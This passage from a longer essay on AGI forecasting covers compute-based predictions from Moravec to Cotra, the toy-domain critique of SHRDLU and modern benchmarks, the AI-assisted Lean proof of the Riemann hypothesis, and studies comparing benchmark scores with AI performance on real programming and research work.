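Faster machines would have helped the symbolic programs of the 1960s much less. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking four turns further ahead multiplies the work by 30⁴, or 810,000. A million-fold increase in speed therefore lets a program look about four turns further ahead, or perhaps eight with the best methods of skipping hopeless branches. That helps a lot in chess but very little with kitchen tasks, which involve far more possible actions at each step. The founders needed both more computing power and methods that could make good use of it.

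### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods which make good use of computing power work best in the long run. He wrote that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but then the systems stop improving. General methods based on search and learning keep getting better as computing gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

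New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer vision researcher who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised network structures. In early 2021, a simple system with far more training compute outperformed them. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and was persuaded by the simpler, compute-heavy approach.

Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, successful image networks treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture because a person designed them to. This is a fair qualification, and it also applies to language models, whose structure people also designed. But the larger problem with using Sutton's lesson in a forecast is that it only compares methods. It gives good reason to expect AGI, if it comes, to come from large-scale learning, but it doesn't help predict whether that would happen in 2028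 or 2058.

### When the computers arrived and AGI didn't

Three claims about computing power are easy to confuse: that a large amount is necessary for AGI, that it is sufficient by itself, and that it is sufficient with existing training methods. The first claim is well supported for every known method, although McCarthy could still be right about some method nobody has found.

The record is much worse for the idea that computing power is enough by itself. The three forecasts that Moravec and David Waltz made from 1971 to 1992 all extrapolated computer power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his expectations changed.

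| When | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | about 10¹² | Apollo-scale project costing billions of dollars | in about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | about 10¹² | supercomputer | in about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

(The preface to the last of these, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, allows forty years, which would be 2038.)

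Moravec's predicted dates moved back by more than forty years, mostly because he kept assuming a smaller budget. He had found that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to a thousand dollars delays the date by a little over thirty years, and raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds another ten. His first date assumed that somebody would pay for an AI programme on the scale of Apollo, and nobody did. Companies are now spending on roughly that scale, so that particular mistake is unlikely to recur.

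In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted that the hardware for human-level AI would arrive around 2010, though people sometimes say he predicted the AI itself for that date. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. The supercomputer came early. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over ten trillion operations per second. But 2010 passed without human-level AI. By 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, and it did not bring human-level AI either.

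Computers with brain-scale processing power had existed for years by 2004, but software did not follow as quickly as Moravec had hoped in 1976. He could fairly answer that AI researchers didn't have those machines. His own company's robots that year ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to a guppy's brain.

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) estimated that the best computers of the day had at most one four-millionth of the brain's power, but he still thought hardware would be the easiest part of building an intelligent machine. He said AI also lacked a science of cognition, and that programmers could never write such a large system by hand, so it would have to learn much of its structure from experience. Most of the knowledge in language models does come from data, but developers built them without the science of cognition that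 Waltz thought they would need.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report addresses the weakness in Moravec's method by estimating the computation needed to train an AGI as well as to run one. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write, so an estimate of training compute reflects at least some of the difficulty of creating the software. Cotra used several "biological anchors" to estimate the training compute. She then forecast when developers could afford the training run by estimating how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much developers would be willing to spend.

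The smallest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, does 10²⁴ operations. The largest anchor is all the computation that nervous systems did during the evolution of humans, about 10⁴¹ operations. The other anchors fall in between and combine the size of the brain with what researchers know about how much data neural networks need.

GPT-4's training used about 20 times the lifetime amount, and Grok 4's about 500 times. Neither is an AGI, so the lifetime amount is not enough with the methods their developers used. Cotra had given this anchor little weight, since a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. But the smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on which ones a person believes.

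Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, criticises the report from the opposite side to the sceptics. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he says he thinks its median of about 30 years was badly reasoned and made people complacent. One respondent defends the method as flawed but better than any other way of predicting timelines, and agrees that the dates were too late, mainly because the report left out how much AI would speed up progress before AGI.

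The same author acknowledges that the weakest step is the assumption that human designs lag behind natural ones by about the same factor in many different fields. This assumption is supported by an eight-page document, and the author would want a precise method, more examples and a check that the gap stays the same over time. Biological anchors are therefore better than Moravec's hardware forecasts, but they still can't establish that known training methods will produce AGI at any particular amount of compute. Anyone who believes they will has to rely on what models can do as their training grows.

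### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI has found that the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of four to five a year. Better chips account for only part of this growth, and the rest has to come from bigger budgets. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million and used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The table is calculated on the assumption that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that chips deliver 40% more compute per dollar and per unit of electricity each year.

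| | Grok 4, 2025 | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Cost | $0.5 billion | $170 billion | $59 trillion |
| Electricity | 0.3 TWh | 106 TWh | 36,000 TWh |

After ten years of growth at this rate, the cost would be around half of what the world economy produces in a year, and the electricity needed would be more than the whole world currently generates, so growth must slow well before 2035.

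The five-year figures are very large but may be achievable. A dozen big nuclear reactors could supply the electricity in about a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, so spending $170 billion is conceivable if that growth continues and investors stay confident. Chips may be harder to obtain, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and new factories take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is about one year's growth short of the table's five-year figure, so the physical limits leave room for several more years of fast growth.

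Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that progress will slow for a different reason: the boost from reinforcement learning will fade as it takes up more of the training compute. Scaling it up tenfold raises total compute by only 9% when it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times bigger when it starts at half. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, because a model may work for hours on a task and get back only a pass or a fail. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from using 100 times more compute to answer questions takes about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

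The arithmetic about budgets is hard to dispute. One reply is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute developers need. Epoch AI found that the compute required to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Another reply is that METR's latest measurements show no slowdown yet, but Ord's argument is about what happens after the cheap increases run out, so measurements made before then can't refute it. If developers need a new training method to keep up the pace, the forecast depends on an invention, as Moravec's did.

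A forecaster who thinks computing power drives progress should therefore give AGI a higher chance of arriving in a given year now than in the late 2030s. If the fast growth in computing power ends before AGI arrives, further improvements will have to come more slowly, from better algorithms and ordinary advances in chips.

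## Toy domains, and whether today's benchmarks are toy domains

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was the most impressive AI program of its time. It held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table, and moved them with a simulated arm. Nobody managed to extend the program far beyond its table, though someone who read a transcript could easily have concluded that computers were close to understanding English. Some sceptics think today's benchmarks make AI look better than it is in the same way.

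### How SHRDLU worked

A user could tell SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. The program parsed the sentence and turned its meaning into a small procedure that searched a list of everything on the table for a matching block. To move the block, the program set up smaller goals, such as putting down what the arm was holding and clearing the top of the block. It recorded these goals, so it could also answer questions about why it had made a move.

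SHRDLU resolved ambiguities by checking what was on the table. In "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", either the pyramid is already on the block or the block is already in the box. SHRDLU looked for a blue pyramid on a block, and if there wasn't one, it chose the other reading. A user could also teach it a new word, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then ask it to build one.

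All this worked because the list of objects was short, complete and correct. Winograd had also written the meaning of each word as a procedure that dealt only with properties like shape, size, colour and position. SHRDLU could answer questions about which blocks the user owned, but Herbert Simon pointed out that it only checked whether a block had the tag "owned". To make it talk about a kitchen, someone would have had to write procedures for thousands of objects and for facts like milk going off. SHRDLU would also have had no complete list of the kitchen's contents to check a sentence against.

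SHRDLU was fragile even within its own toy domain. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program reliable enough to hand to someone else. He thought the pressure to give good demonstrations had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages".

### Combinatorial explosion

SHRDLU's tabletop world was also small enough to search. If a program plans by trying every sequence of moves, with *b* moves available at each step and the goal *d* steps away, it has *b*ᵈ sequences to try. The table shows how that number grows when *b* and *d* both double, and then double again.

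| Moves available at each step | Steps to the goal | Sequences to try | Time at a million sequences a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 8 | 26 billion | 7 hours |
| 40 | 16 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A programmer who knows about blocks can avoid it by having the program put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But this method works only because the table always has room and blocks can be left there indefinitely, so it doesn't help with a task like cooking a meal.

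James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, made the combinatorial explosion central to a report on AI that Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973. He argued that it was a general cause of the field's disappointments, because methods that worked on small problems broke down on larger ones. Most of the programs that did well had a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject built into them. The British government then cut support for AI research at most universities.

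John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was right, but they hadn't solved it, because each new subject still needed its own heuristics.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a broader criticism since 1965, that AI researchers kept succeeding on a simple case and mistaking that success for a first step towards solving the general one. He later called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's point about narrow and general intelligence builds on this fallacy.

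Dreyfus also argued that a blocks world isn't a small piece of the real world. When people talk about a limited subject, such as a shop or a birthday party, they draw on what they know about money, manners, children and much else. He concluded that researchers couldn't give a machine common sense by joining many small worlds together.

He was right about SHRDLU, but his argument doesn't show how to recognise a dead end in advance. Some simple cases really are first steps. Galileo studied balls rolling down smooth slopes, and the results helped to explain how cannonballs and planets move. SHRDLU's failure suggests four tests for telling a toy domain from a useful simplification:

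- The domain is closed, so nothing outside it can affect the answer.
- It is fully specified, so the program gets an exact description of the situation, the permitted moves and the goal.
- Its designers built it with the method in mind.
- The cost of solving it explodes when somebody enlarges it.

Chess is closed and fully specified, but so is much of accountancy, so success in a domain with those two features can still be worth something. A domain is more worrying if it was designed to suit the method or if the method fails on larger versions of it, because success then depends on someone having kept the problem easy.

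### How benchmarks do on the four tests

| Domain | Closed? | Fully specified? | Built to suit the method? | Does the cost explode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU's table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Mostly | Mostly | No, but chosen to suit automatic scoring | Not so far |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Yes | No, players have to discover the rules | No, built to resist current AI | Unclear |
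| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | Yes | Yes | No, built to resist current AI | Not within the set |
| Open problems in mathematics | Yes | Usually | No | For blind search, yes |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets the code and a written description of the fault, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The code was written by people who weren't thinking about AI benchmarks, and some of the projects are very large. The computation needed hasn't exploded with longer software tasks either, since METR's time horizons keep growing. But SWE-bench is limited to faults that came with automatic tests, which leaves out a lot of what programmers do.

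In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped screen the benchmark's problems in 2024, published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark.

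Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better because it has already seen the answers. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, and thezvi noted in late November that Epoch's reviews had found severe issues in some other common benchmarks. The bugs are still real problems even when the tests are faulty, but contamination is more like what happened with SHRDLU, because a model that has seen the answers is giving a rehearsed performance.

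Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the claims people base on benchmark scores, even when the scores are accurate. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests, as measures of general vision and general language understanding. Any such collection is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it, so a high score can't establish a general ability.

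This is a good argument against inferring AGI from any one benchmark. It is weaker against many unrelated benchmarks, especially when the same model does well on all of them. SHRDLU couldn't have played draughts, and in 2021 researchers commonly trained a separate copy of a model for each test. GPT-6 Astra can fix software, play unfamiliar games and solve research-level mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on this generality. It gives each model a single score, which would predict the model's results badly if every benchmark required a separate ability.

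A sceptic can reply that developers train their models on many kinds of checkable task, so what looks like one general ability could be a large collection of narrow ones. That may be partly true. But a large enough collection of narrow abilities would still amount to AGI, so the sceptic has to show that the collection has important gaps.

### Benchmarks built to resist AI

Winograd chose a world his methods could handle, whereas the makers of today's hardest benchmarks look for tasks that existing systems fail. One example is ARC-AGI, a series that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In its first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When the second version came out in March 2025, the best systems scored in single digits, although ordinary people could solve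 the puzzles. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted only a little longer. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores come from slightly different sets. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, but neither this nor the changes to the problem set comes close to explaining so large a rise.

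Results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. The benchmark puts the player in a simple game without instructions, and people can solve all of its environments. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back the model's moves. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game.

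The surrounding software accounted for 37 points of the score. If that software is a general-purpose notebook, it is fair to count it as part of the system, since people can take notes too. If engineers had tuned it to this kind of game, the result would be more like SHRDLU's, because it would depend partly on human knowledge of the domain. Testing the same software on unrelated tasks would show which is the case. The standard harness is the better guide to progress, and even there the best score rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra an AGI.

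A benchmark that is hard for AI when it is published can become easy once developers know the format, because they can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. The rapid progress on these benchmarks is therefore evidence that developers can quickly teach models almost any task with a clear score. It is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

### Open problems in mathematics

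Mathematics is the hardest case for the toy-domain argument. It is as closed as SHRDLU's blocks world, since a proof depends only on axioms and rules of logic, and a computer can check every step. But nobody simplified its open problems to suit a computer program, and no developer could train a model on solutions that did not exist.

At the end of 2025, AI had made only modest progress on open problems in mathematics. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) reports that the AI system Aristotle proved a weaker version of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for almost thirty years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, said the solution was fairly short and easy and might have been in the training data. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt says in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* that GPT-5 solved an open problem in algebraic geometry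 by itself, but other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the proof.

The results of 2026 were much larger. In May an OpenAI model disproved a better-known conjecture of Erdős, about distances between points in a plane. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. A month later OpenAI released about 700 results. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, they included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics.

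That problem was the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 suggestion that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from mathematicians' estimates. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude tried over 600 approaches to the hypothesis and failed, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. Claude did find a new result on a related question. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

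On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Few people had expected this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

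### What the checks cover

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, instead of an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. A proof like this could still mislead people if the checker had a bug, if the code relied on a hidden assumption, or if the theorem it proved wasn't the Riemann hypothesis.

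Mathematicians tested for all three:

- They ran several checkers that different people had written in different languages. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.
- They confirmed that the proof used no extra unproven assumptions, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.
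- They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes how that statement got there, more than a year before the proof. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the question to suit the answer.

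On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some checks were still running the next day, including another pass of the full proof through Lean's standard kernel. The proof also covers a broader family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every generalisation of the hypothesis.

Anthropic researchers and Claude then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version on 26 November and found no errors. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong.

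People don't understand the proof yet, though. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had read even the shortened version in full. Rubinstein's 265-page account of the ideas is incomplete. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

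The other results of 2026 are less secure. OpenAI wrote its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean too, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes. But mathematicians were still checking whether it was correct almost a month after the announcement, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* still treated its correctness as an open question in November. OpenAI has warned that the October results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Riemann proof is therefore the most reliable of these results as evidence about AI.

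### What the Riemann proof says about toy domains

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's account of the work, which begins with what Alpöge calls a "toy setting". This appears to be a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians proved that version in the twentieth century. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that has the same zeros many times over. Such a function is easy to construct with polynomials because they can be differentiated, while whole numbers can't be.

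Alpöge says he guided the work to a similar situation for whole numbers. Ideas from the toy setting led him and Claude to try replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expects that idea to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he hasn't yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

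In this case, success in a toy domain was a first step towards the general problem, but getting from one to the other took much more work. ITHome reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original code, and the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

The proof also answers Lighthill's objection, at least for mathematics. If each line of the 76,000-line version had only ten plausible alternatives, a blind search would face 10⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs, so faster computers alone could never have found it. Programs in the 1960s chose which steps to try using heuristics that a programmer had written for one kind of problem. Claude learned to do much of this in training, and the same model can also write software and answer questions about history.

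The case is weaker as evidence that AI can do research by itself. Alpöge is one of the best mathematicians of his generation, and he chose the approach. A different person directed Claude's failed attempt in the summer, and the model may also have changed since, so it is hard to say how much of the later success was due to Alpöge. The *Hindustan Times* article "The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI" describes the work as "centaur science", in which a person and a machine find something that neither could have found alone.

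It is also unclear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which would include much of the work of improving AI. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because Lean can check a proof within hours, which lets a model learn from an enormous number of attempts, but nobody can test wedding plans on that scale.

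Current systems have therefore largely escaped two of the four features of a toy domain, the two that did the most damage in the 1960s. They succeed in domains that nobody designed to suit them and can handle problems too large for blind search. But their clearest successes are still in closed domains with an exact goal. A forecast of AGI also needs evidence from work where people disagree about the goal and mistakes can take months to show up.

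## Whether success on tests carries over to real work

SHRDLU never did a job for anyone outside its laboratory. Language models now do paid work in many companies, so researchers can compare their performance at work with their test scores. The models do much worse at work than their scores suggest, but they are useful and getting better. If benchmarks were toy domains in the full sense, the models should fail at ordinary work, as SHRDLU would have.

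### Well-specified and messy tasks

A well-specified task, such as "change this program so that it passes these tests", comes with everything needed to do it and a clear rule for when it is finished. A messy task leaves some of this open. The goal may be vague, other people may have to agree, the situation may change halfway through, or a mistake may be impossible to undo. Benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks because a computer usually has to mark the answers.

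When METR introduced the time horizon, it also tried to measure how messy its tasks were. It scored tasks on 16 features, such as whether the situation was new, whether resources were limited, and whether the person had to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had about three of these features, and none had more than eight. METR's researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

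Todd points out in *the most important graph in ai right* that models did worse on METR's messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. He concludes that AI is on track to handle messy work too, but will take longer. That is a reasonable inference about tasks with up to eight of the messiness features. Applying it to writing a research paper means extrapolating to much messier work than METR had tested.

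METR was cautious about what its trend meant. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as being a remote executive assistant. METR also says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In one comparison from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. About 38% of its solutions passed the tests, but none was good enough to add to the project without changes. The reviewers estimated that a solution that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes to fix, mostly because of missing documentation, missing tests and untidy code.

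Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study found that maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed its tests. This is a little harsh on the models, because a human contributor would normally get a reviewer's comments and a chance to fix the code. Even so, anyone who took a score of 80% to mean that a model does 80% of the job would have overestimated it by about a factor of two.

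### Experiments with programmers

The best-known experiment on real work is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether they could use AI. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

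These were difficult conditions for an AI assistant. The developers were already familiar with very large programs, and their projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. Still, one might have expected a model that does well on software benchmarks to help at least a bit. The trial also shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI is helping them, which is a reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

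METR started a follow-up later in 2025 with newer models. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models materially speed developers up. Its reason is that some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot, so the estimates probably understate the speedup.

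The trial could miss most of AI's benefit if developers kept out tasks that would be tedious to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving. Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, so the time from the start to the end of a task no longer measured how much of their own time it took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

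In November 2026 METR tried another design, in which everybody does the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large difference between two models released in the same year, but it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The task was also well specified, since a script's speed is easy to measure.

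### More code, and slightly more software

Trials measure single tasks, but employers and customers care about the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

It is tempting to conclude that the extra code was worthless, but the numbers don't require that. Suppose writing code takes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) and leaves the rest as it was. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

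1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *c* is about 36%. So even if the code were good, the result would be the same if programmers spent just over a third of their time writing it and the rest on planning, reviewing, testing and talking to users. Downloads are harder to explain this way. Either people didn't much want the additional software, or there is a limit to how much software they will try.

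Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research, which is among the messiest kinds of work. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers led to much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and scientists may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Rejection is also normal in this field, where the leading conferences turn down most submissions. Still, the agents had no trouble with the engineering, the part of research most like a benchmark, but failed at the rest.

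Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That includes Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's own Capabilities Index. Epoch is a small research group with demanding standards, so a model could fall short there and still be good enough for many office jobs. But the result counts against treating the index as a measure of how close AI is to replacing researchers.

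### What OpenAI's records show

The most detailed data on real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI system to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether the agent succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes. In over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

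OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* break the results down further.

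| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

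People often say that AI does well wherever a computer can check the answer, but that doesn't fully explain the results in the table. Agents do worst at code for running models, even though anyone can test whether it works and measure its speed. Communication is near the top, although it has no automatic check. Some kinds of work may involve longer tasks, so the table can't show how much checkability matters.

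The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. But if people hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the success rate understates the improvement. These figures also can't be compared with Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, because Anthropic counts work where Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and partly relies on Claude's own ratings.

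OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. Their median use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. METR's trial gives some reason to doubt such answers. A better sign is that fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held for technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

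An agent that fails half the time can be useful if its failures are easy to spot. If an agent has a 46% chance of success on a three-hour task, checking its work takes ten minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever it fails, the average time is 10 + 0.54 × 180 = 107 minutes, a saving of about 40%. If checking takes more than 83 minutes, there is no saving. OpenAI's staff complain of work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction, and failures like that make checking slow.

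### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these records to test time horizons derived from benchmarks. He used the five-point rule to convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into 80% time horizons, then compared them with the length of task at which agents inside the companies succeed 80% of the time. That length was about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by more than a factor of 100.

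The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in AI's favour. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and the tools it relies on sometimes break. He says the size of the adjustment is uncertain but makes little difference to his conclusions.

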